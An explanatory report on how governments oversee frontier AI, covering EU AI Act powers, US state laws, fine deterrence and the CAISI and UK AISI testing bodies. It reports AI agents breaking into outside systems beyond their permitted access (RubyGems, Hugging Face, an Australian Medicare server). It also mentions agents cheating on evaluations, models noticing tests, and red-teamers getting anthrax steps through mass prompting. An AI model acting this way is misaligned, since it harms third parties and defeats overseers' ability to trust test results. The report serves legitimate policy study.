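# How well governments can oversee advanced AI, and how far it depends on who is in office

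## What does government oversight of advanced AI consist of, and what would show that it works?

In government oversight of advanced AI, officials set rules for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, gather information from them, test their models, enforce the rules and respond to incidents. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A general-purpose model can write software, draft a contract or plan an experiment, whereas most earlier AI systems did a single job. An overseer is any public body that carries out part of this oversight, including those that cannot compel a developer to do anything, such as CAISI, a testing center in the US Commerce Department, and UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute.

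Pressure for oversight has risen as AI models have become more capable. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (AP, 2026) describes frontier models that solve complex problems on their own and have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

Governments have defined "frontier" AI in at least two ways. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A June 2026 order by President Trump instead uses a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that US security agencies build, to decide which systems qualify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day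 government access to frontier models*. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but that number is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A benchmark measures abilities directly, but it requires a finished or nearly finished model, and outsiders cannot check which developers are covered while the tests stay secret.

### The five functions, with cars as a parallel

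Car safety shows how these functions work in a mature field. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets **rules** in the form of standards for equipment such as brakes, seat belts and airbags. The manufacturer certifies that a car meets the standards and fixes a label to the door jamb; NHTSA does not approve the car before sale (Canis 2021, *Motor Vehicle Safety*). The nearest AI equivalent is looser. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

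To gather **information**, NHTSA keeps a database of crashes and requires manufacturers to file early-warning reports on safety problems. AI overseers want similar reports of serious incidents, and notice when a company rewrites its framework.

The comparison with cars is weaker for **testing**. NHTSA buys cars from dealers, like any customer, and tests them in its own facilities. An overseer that wants to examine an AI model before release needs the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access. Cars are also tested by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which has no legal authority and began crash tests in 1995 to encourage designs better than federal standards require.

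**Enforcement** for cars starts with NHTSA asking the manufacturer to recall a car in which investigators have found a safety defect. If the company refuses, the agency can issue a formal decision and eventually order a recall, with free repairs for the owner. For AI, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal, described options ranging from voluntary certification, through regulators with power to detect and penalize violations, to requiring a license to develop or deploy a model. It concluded that self-regulation alone was probably insufficient. Three bills before Congress in December 2026, none of which is law, would give the government power to block dangerous models, and one would require approval before any advanced model's release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

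**Incident response** disappoints more often than any other oversight function. In 2015 NHTSA ordered the largest recall in its history, covering more than 63 million Takata airbags, but nearly 16 million of the potentially defective ones were still in cars in January 2021. With AI, the difficulty depends on how the developer released the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that the public has downloaded.

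Governments have often adopted these functions without making them enforceable. Schwab and colleagues reviewed provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas. Only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings.

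### Four legal forms, and who can undo each

How long a piece of oversight lasts depends on its legal form. A *statute* is a law passed by a legislature. The Federation of American Scientists noted in *What Can President Trump "Undo"?, & More from CRS*, a summary of research written for Congress, that no US president can repeal one alone. Repeal takes another statute, though a court can also strike the law down. Passing a statute is hard, which protects existing ones but also makes new ones hard to get. The House Science Committee approved eleven bills from a bipartisan AI package in the summer of 2026, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none had reached the House floor.

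State laws have a further weakness, which is that Congress can preempt them, or override them with federal law. Whether a president can do the same by executive order is disputed. In December 2025 Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, responded that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

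An *agency rule* is a binding regulation that an agency writes under powers a statute gives it. The agency must publish a draft, take public comments, consider them, sometimes publish a second draft, and then issue a final rule that takes effect at least 30 days later. This process is slow. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to issue 22 rules. By 2022 the agency had issued six, all of them late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). A new administration must also follow a set procedure to repeal a rule, which protects existing rules by slowing their repeal.

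An *executive order* is a president's written instruction to the federal government. Its legal effect varies, and its authority must come from the Constitution or a statute (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). An order takes effect at once, and the next president can revoke it just as fast. In April 1992, George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union. Clinton reversed him in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush in 2009 (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, 2024). Trump likewise revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025 (the law firm Ropes & Gray, 2026).

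A *voluntary framework* is an arrangement that companies may join or leave without legal penalty. In September 2026 the heads of six companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Either the companies or the government can therefore stop taking part. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

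Voluntary arrangements can outlive binding ones. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when Trump revoked Biden's order, he left in place the safety commitments that companies had made to the Biden White House. Keeping them demanded nothing of anyone, since the government had set up no way to monitor them. An executive order can also rely on voluntary participation. Trump's June 2026 order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before wider release. Companies may decline, and the next president may cancel the invitation.

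### Activity, behavior and harm

There are three ways to measure whether oversight works, and they can give different answers. The easiest is to count *activity*, such as tests run, reports filed and frameworks published, but this can make a regulator look more effective than it is. Congress had ordered 19 reports from NHTSA alongside the 22 rules, and by 2022 the agency had finished all 19, so a count of reports alone would have shown no problem.

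*Changed company behavior* is a better measure but takes more work to assess. Wang and colleagues turned the 2023 White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company might have good reasons to keep its security private. A larger problem is that a high score does not show whether a company acted because of its pledge or would have done the same without it.

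Developers can also change their commitments after publishing them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies' own accounts of their revisions did not identify 64% of material changes by a strict standard, or 30% by a lenient one. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because an AI system did the first coding and Zhu, working alone, adjudicated only about a third of the rows. Some of the revisions also predate the European and Californian duties to publish. A regulator that checked only whether each company had a current framework online would have missed nearly all of these changes.

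The most important measure of oversight is how much harm it prevents, which researchers can estimate for cars. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, with benefits of $17.3 trillion against costs of roughly $1 trillion. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* applies measurements of how much each safety feature reduces the risk of death to records of fatal crashes, and calculates how many more people would have died without those features. This works because crashes are common, the government records every fatal one, and cars with and without a given feature share the roads for years. Electronic stability control, for instance, first became standard on one make in 1998 and was still in only 22% of light vehicles in 2012.

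None of those conditions holds for the harms that worry AI overseers most, such as a model that helps someone cause a mass-casualty attack. Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that oversight works. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year if oversight does nothing and 0.5% a year if it works. Ten years without one would be about 90% likely if oversight does nothing and 95% likely if it works. An observer who started out evenly split would end the decade 51% confident that oversight works. If a catastrophe did occur in that decade, the observer's confidence would fall only to about 34%.

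In practice nobody knows the 1% either. *Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of ignorance, both of which apply to frontier AI. In the first, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, people can list the possible events but cannot put probabilities on them. In the second, which the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty, nobody has yet thought of some of the relevant events.

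Near misses are one possible substitute for the missing measurement of whether oversight works. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models, running in test environments, got into outside systems without authorization. UK AISI recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten test runs. Such events are frequent enough to count, but the count could rise because models got worse or because reporting became more honest. The reports are also patchy, since Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report near misses in the regimes they mapped.

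A flaw that an overseer finds and a developer fixes before release is stronger evidence, because the cause of the improvement is visible. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic listed vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found in their 2026 models. Nobody can observe whether an attacker would have exploited them.

Test scores can also be evidence that oversight works, if someone has tied them to real outcomes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety can estimate how many lives are saved by improvements in its crash-test results because it has decades of data on road deaths to compare them with. No comparable data show how many injuries a better score on an AI safety test prevents. Lawmakers can at least plan for measurement from the start. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades national policies on whether they set quantifiable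 objectives, collect relevant data and define performance metrics. A law that does none of these things might still work, but it would be hard to show that it did.

### What "leadership" means

People who say that oversight depends on political leadership may mean that it depends on leaders' political orientation, competence or motives. Orientation means their party and policy aims. Competence means whether they fill posts, meet deadlines and understand the technical advice they receive. Motives concern whether they use a power for its legal purpose or to reward friends and punish critics.

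Outsiders can easily confuse a preference for less regulation, mismanagement and improper motives. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had no Senate-confirmed head from 2017 until at least January 2021. A vacancy like that could reflect a wish for less regulation or mismanagement, and the agency's work suffers in much the same way. Improper motives are even harder to identify, because officials rarely announce them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the June 2026 order could open the way to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. He was describing what the order makes possible, not reporting how anyone had used it.

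A president's party does not settle any of the three. Consider two hypothetical presidents, Ames and Boyd, from a party that campaigns for light regulation. Ames still wants binding tests for models that could help a novice make a pathogen. She appoints a director with laboratory experience, and when a model fails, she holds it back even though its maker gave money to her campaign. Boyd wants no tests. He leaves the director's post empty for a year and misses the statute's deadlines. He then uses the statute's emergency power to delay a model that had passed, because the company's chief executive had criticized him.

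### Three claims to test

The argument over AI oversight comes down to three claims, each of which evidence could count against. The first is that oversight needs legal authority and skilled staff, which would be wrong if overseers without them changed company behavior as much as well-equipped ones. The second is that results depend on who governs, which would be hard to maintain if rules, testing and enforcement held steady when governments changed. The third is that technology changes faster than the law, which limits oversight under every government. Lawyers call this the pacing problem, and the claim would be weakened if rules kept shaping company behavior through several generations of models.

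When a technology moves quickly, legislators cannot write every detail in advance, so they give officials more discretion to decide whether and how to act. Wide discretion may be the only way to keep up, but it also leaves more decisions to whoever holds office.

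## Which legal powers does an overseer need?

An overseer of frontier AI can hold five main legal powers: to demand information, test models, require corrections, stop a model and fine its developer. The European Union's AI Act grants all five, though their scope is partly disputed. American state laws mainly grant the power to collect certain reports and fine companies that fail to send them.

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for these companies through its AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but the legislature then repealed the original article and substituted a new one, according to the New York State Senate's bill text. The new version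 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. China's interim measures, in force since August 2023, require companies to file many generative AI services with the internet regulator before opening them to the public.

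### Demanding information

Without the power to demand information, an overseer learns only what a company volunteers or an outsider discovers. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, reached an online software library called RubyGems during testing. The public learned of it in September from independent security researchers, who said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had sent the Commission's AI Office no formal incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026).

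Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. A company can be fined for failing to comply or for sending incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office sent its first requests in late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). One set concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

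The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' agents broke into outside organizations that summer. Both companies had briefed the Commission before going public, according to a Reuters report carried in Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, so the EU would have heard about the incidents without using its powers. But a company chooses which questions to answer in a voluntary briefing, and the AI Office found the documents that the two had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

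The American state laws mostly specify in advance what companies must report. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, and give California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's reports will go to the Department of Financial Services, which may pass them to the attorney general and other government bodies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies can plan for a fixed list, but it may not give officials the information they need when something happens that legislators did not foresee.

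The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Biden administration used it to require reports on advanced models. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law & AI ranked the act among the most promising existing powers but concluded that existing law could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI. Congress also has to keep renewing the act.

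### Testing before release and during internal use

An overseer that relies on a developer's documents and cannot run its own tests has trouble telling a careful evaluation from a careless one. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as biological attacks or a loss of human control over a model.

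Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which sets the procedural rules for these evaluations, goes further than most voluntary arrangements. Evaluators may receive any access that the developer's own employees have, including to the model weights. The Commission may also require the company to turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do. A developer that could read the test questions in those logs could prepare its next model for them.

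A legal right of access does not guarantee access in practice. The EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders, and an EU official admitted this could happen again, according to the AFP report *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. The AI Act also does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

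China comes closer to that. Its interim measures require a security assessment and a filing for AI services that are open to the public and could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard asked companies to draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank and get acceptable answers to 90% of them. Much of this testing concerns political and other unlawful content, so a model could pass and still be dangerous in a hacker's hands. The measures also exempt models not offered to the Chinese public, including those a company uses only internally.

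Many of the 2026 incidents happened during internal use. A model in testing has no customers, but it can still do damage if it can reach the internet. Whether the AI Act covers such models is disputed. The Commission said in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that developers' duties run from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules do not cover research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation that depends on when a company places something on the market.

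The Commission's reading is more convincing for companies' duties than for the regulator's remedies. A company can assess and reduce a model's risks before release, but a regulator cannot withdraw a model from the market before it has been released. Until a court rules, a developer would have a serious argument against an order over an unreleased model.

US federal testing before release still depends on the voluntary 2026 framework, and California's law gives the state no power to test models. The Illinois audits will bring in outsiders, but such audits usually check whether a company follows its own procedures rather than testing the model.

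### Requiring corrections

An overseer that finds a flaw but cannot order a fix has to persuade the developer to make one. Persuasion can work, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's responses to UK AISI's findings suggest, but it is less likely to work when the fix would delay a launch.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be serious. The text calls this a "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined, so it works much like an order. If a company offers commitments during talks, the Commission can also make them binding. The 2023 White House commitments had no such mechanism.

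A correction aimed at a single model may not last. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can tell regulators it has shut the model down and moved to another. He suggested measures such as restricting internet access until the company has dealt with the safety problem. Anthropic's incidents show why that might work better. Three of its models broke into real organizations because a configuration error had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Withdrawing those models would have left the error in place for the next model.

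California has no comparable power to order a fix. Its attorney general can sue a large developer for violating SB 53 if the developer fails to follow its own safety framework. But the company writes that framework and may revise it, and most of the revisions Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment.

### Stopping a model

Some problems cannot wait for a negotiated correction. Under Article 93, the Commission may restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The July 2026 procedural rules add an emergency power. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, the Commission may keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, based only on an apparent breach. Without that power, a regulator might have to build a full case while the model stayed in use. For example, a company facing a fine has at least 21 days to respond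 to the Commission's preliminary findings.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the EU could use these powers "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He also thought an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

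A stop order applies only within the borders of the government that issues it. A European order would take a model off the European market, but the developer could keep running it in California, and an agent there could still attack a European server. No American law described here gives a state or federal overseer a power like the EU's. In China, regulators can order a service to suspend operations if its provider refuses to correct a violation.

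### Are the fines large enough?

Information requests and orders need some penalty behind them. A company that weighs only costs and benefits will obey a rule if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. If a developer could make an extra $50 million by releasing a model before it finishes the required safety work, and the chance of having to pay the fine were 25%, the fine would have to exceed $50 million ÷ 0.25, or $200 million, to deter it.

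New York's amended RAISE Act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table treats one euro as one dollar for simplicity.

| | Developer with $500 million revenue | Developer with $20 billion revenue |
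|---|---|---|
| RAISE maximum, first violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Average cost at 25% detection | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| EU maximum | $15 million | $600 million |
| Average cost at 25% detection | $3.75 million | $150 million |
| Fine needed to deter a $50 million gain | $200 million | $200 million |

The RAISE fine would not deter either company, because even a company certain of being caught would pay $1 million to make $50 million. New York would have to prove about 68 separate violations for the fines to exceed $200 million. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, but those fines would also have been too small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

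The state penalties may not apply to this example. New York's attorney general can sue a large developer for missing reports or false statements, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A company that released a risky model early and reported truthfully might owe nothing. The penalties are better suited to enforcing reporting, because a report usually costs little to send. With a 25% chance of detection, a $1 million fine deters a company from skipping a report if doing so saves it less than $250,000. It won't deter a company that expects the report to cause a scandal costing more than that.

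The EU fine would deter the larger company but not the smaller one. If a company gains $50 million by breaking the rule and has a 25% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $200 million to deter it, which requires annual revenue above about $6.7 billion. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, a chance of detection above about 8% would be enough. But a large developer probably has more than $50 million to gain from an early release. For any company above the €15 million floor, a 25% chance of a 3% fine costs an average of 0.75% of annual revenue, which is less than three days' sales. If an early release took more than that from a rival, breaking the rule would still be profitable.

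These calculations also assume that a company that is caught pays the maximum fine. Under Article 101, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If a company that is caught has only a 50% chance of paying the maximum, *p* falls to 12.5% and the fine needed rises to $400 million. The EU maximum for the larger company is still higher than that.

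An overseer can raise the chance of detection, *p*, more easily than a legislature can raise the penalty, *F*. The AI Office has opened an anonymous reporting channel for engineers, contractors and others who work with AI developers. In the RubyGems case, by contrast, outsiders took about four months to expose an incident that the company had not formally reported.

A stop order gives a developer more reason to comply because it directly cuts sales. If the larger developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a 55-day ban from that market would cost it about $600 million in sales, as much as the maximum fine.

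### The Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent found a way to run commands on the Medicare server. It read parts of internal files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

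OpenAI was slow to report the breach. Its security team had documented it by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles on September 1 and did not mention it, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). On September 10 OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for security tips, and staff noticed the message the next day. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

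Australia had no AI law that required notice. "Currently, we have no federal oversight of AI models," Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told The Straits Times (*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, 2026). The country's general breach-notification scheme protects personal information and requires the organization that holds the data to give notice. The table shows how four other reporting rules would have applied if each had been in force and had covered OpenAI. All deadlines run from August 12.

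| Rule | Who would receive notice | Deadline | Would it cover this breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | August 27 (15 days) | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | August 15 (72 hours) | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; August 17 under the code of practice if it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach | Doubtful |
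| House Democrats' request to five developers | Congress | August 14 (48 hours) | Yes, but the request has no legal force |

California's SB 53 does not cover this incident because of how it defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring can also count, but this agent got around the Medicare site's controls, and nothing in the published account shows it deceiving OpenAI. New York's rewritten law follows California's closely, so it probably wouldn't cover the incident either.

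The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Some file names and aggregate statistics from an Australian server probably do not qualify. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, an AI development platform, was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The congressional request (National Law Review, 2026) is the only one of the four that clearly covers misaligned behavior without requiring proof of harm.

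None of the four rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. New York may forward its reports to other government bodies, but does not have to. A more useful rule would require a developer to notify the owner of any system that its model enters without permission, and the affected country's cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of discovery. Australia would then have known by August 15, 26 days earlier than it did.

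Even that rule would have addressed only part of the delay. Of the 83 days between breach and notice, 54 passed before OpenAI's documented discovery, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can even reward a company for not looking for breaches, so it has to come with a duty to monitor. There were also delays within the government. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, partly because OpenAI had used a mailbox that staff checked once a day.

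### The case against binding powers

The Trump administration has opposed binding safety mandates, and a critic can object to their cost, among other things, without denying that AI is dangerous. Suppose that compliance takes 20 employees at $300,000 each, or $6 million a year. That is 1.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year and 0.03% for one that earns $20 billion. Delay may cost the larger company far more than these salaries. If holding a model back for a month costs $50 million, the developer loses that money even if the model turns out to be safe, and users go without the model in the meantime.

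Most of the EU's powers place little burden on a developer until the AI Office has a reason to use them. For instance, the Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 only if the information it has is inadequate or there is a systemic risk to investigate. Licensing, by contrast, makes every covered model wait, including the safe ones, so its supporters need to show that the harm it prevents is worth the delay.

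Another objection is that regulation protects large companies from small ones, because small companies have less revenue to spread the cost over. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found evidence for this in privacy law. In the week after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors. They tended to drop the smaller vendors, and the market became 17% more concentrated. The overall effect had faded by the end of that year, though it lasted among advertising vendors.

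California and New York have responded by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That spares most start-ups, but it also means lighter duties for a company with a very capable model and few customers. A developer just above the line still pays 40 times as much per dollar of revenue as the $20 billion company in the example above.

The objection that rules come too early has the best recent evidence. EU legislators adopted the term "serious incident" in 2024, before any AI agent was known to have broken into a company on its own. Two years later, lawyers disagree about which break-ins the term covers. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but not the RubyGems incident, which suggests that OpenAI reads the term narrowly. Legislators might have written a clearer definition if they had waited.

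But this argument counts more against detailed definitions than against the powers themselves. An overseer does not need to know in advance which incidents matter to ask a company what happened, and the answers help it write better rules. Waiting is also risky, because a government without powers has to legislate after something has gone wrong. Australia is now in that position and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

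## What expertise, staff and money does an overseer need?

A legal right to test a model is of little use if the overseer's staff don't know how to test it. CAISI and UK AISI, the American and British testing bodies, employ respected specialists but have no legal right to test models. Comparing them gives some idea of what expertise and money can achieve without legal powers.

### How officials test a frontier model

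Testers first need more access to a model than an ordinary customer gets. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters, and these safeguards hide what a model can do. Testers want to try the model with its safeguards on, to see whether they work, and with them off, to see what an attacker who got past them could do. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. Testers usually get no access to the training process. UK AISI receives no information about how companies train their top models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, published in May 2026. Without that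 information, it is harder to tell whether a model worked out an answer or had seen the test before.

A red team plays the attacker and tries to break an AI system's safeguards. The New York Times watched four UK AISI experts ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The institute's red team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

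Whether a test finds a flaw in a safeguard depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of getting past the safeguard. A company that tries 100 prompts has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of seeing no failure, and it could then honestly report that the safeguard held. With 5,000 prompts, the chance of at least one failure is above 99%. An overseer that only read the company's report would probably never learn of the flaw. The company might reply that no real criminal could send 5,000 prompts without being noticed. To assess that claim, the overseer needs staff who understand both the attack and the company's monitoring.

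An overseer also needs people who can judge whether a model's answer is dangerous. It takes a biologist with the right laboratory experience to tell whether a recipe for a pathogen is correct and whether it adds anything to a textbook. Judging a cyberattack takes people who have broken into networks or defended them. UK AISI recruits from intelligence agencies, universities and tech companies. CAISI also draws on specialists from other agencies through a task force called TRAINS.

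AI agents are harder to test than chatbots because the final result can look right even when the steps were wrong. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, gave the example of booking a flight, where a tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right one could miss a serious mistake along the way. Kapoor said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Agents can also cheat on evaluations, a problem CAISI has written about on NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*. UK AISI studies whether models notice a test and change their behavior. Cheating could make a model look more capable than it is, and noticing the test could make it look safer, so a score means little until someone has read the transcripts.

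Testing takes computing power and staff time. Suppose testers give an agent 200 tasks, run each one ten times because results vary, and let each run last two hours. That comes to 4,000 hours, or a little over four days with 40 copies working at once. If staff then read one transcript in ten, at half an hour each, they need 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of work for one person. A small team could finish one round within the 30-day window in Trump's June 2026 order, but it might not have time to test the developer's fixes.

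Some of the work also has to happen in secure facilities, because an unreleased model could be stolen and the correct answer to a question about chemical weapons may itself be secret. CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments. Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn asked in the AP story what role government testing plays if the largest companies also set up their own evaluators or hire outside ones. Part of the answer is that a private firm can attack a model's safeguards as well as a government can, but it usually can't check the model's answers against classified knowledge of weapons.

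### CAISI and UK AISI compared

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | $10 million in fiscal 2026, or about $15 million with a loan | About £66 million, or roughly $88 million (September 2026) |
| Staff | About 30 (July 2026) | About 100 (May 2026) |
| Access | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Voluntary; in April 2026, the only non-American government body testing Anthropic's Mythos |
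| Output | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026; White House officials halted public reports in June | Safety gaps in every leading model it has tested; publishes some research and keeps much of it private |

The British budget figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight*, converted at the exchange rate The New York Times used in May. The American headcount is an estimate from Transformer, which reported in July that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. AP puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The two funding ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts a $10 million loan that CAISI is spreading over two years.

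CAISI's budget has stayed at $10 million through a change of president and several generations of models, so Trump's election does not explain the gap in funding. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received the same amount in each of the two previous fiscal years, the first of which ended while Biden was president.

Pay is a problem for both bodies. UK AISI pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the government struggles to hire testing experts because they can easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty", a phrase some UK AISI staff also use.

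A government can't simply outbid the companies for staff. If CAISI paid 30 people $2 million each, it would spend $60 million a year, six times its appropriation. Paying all 30 the British maximum would cost about $5.9 million, leaving well under half of the appropriation for everything else, including computing, travel and secure rooms. UK AISI could pay 100 people its maximum for $19.5 million and have more than three-quarters of its budget left. A small budget therefore limits computing and facilities even more than it limits hiring.

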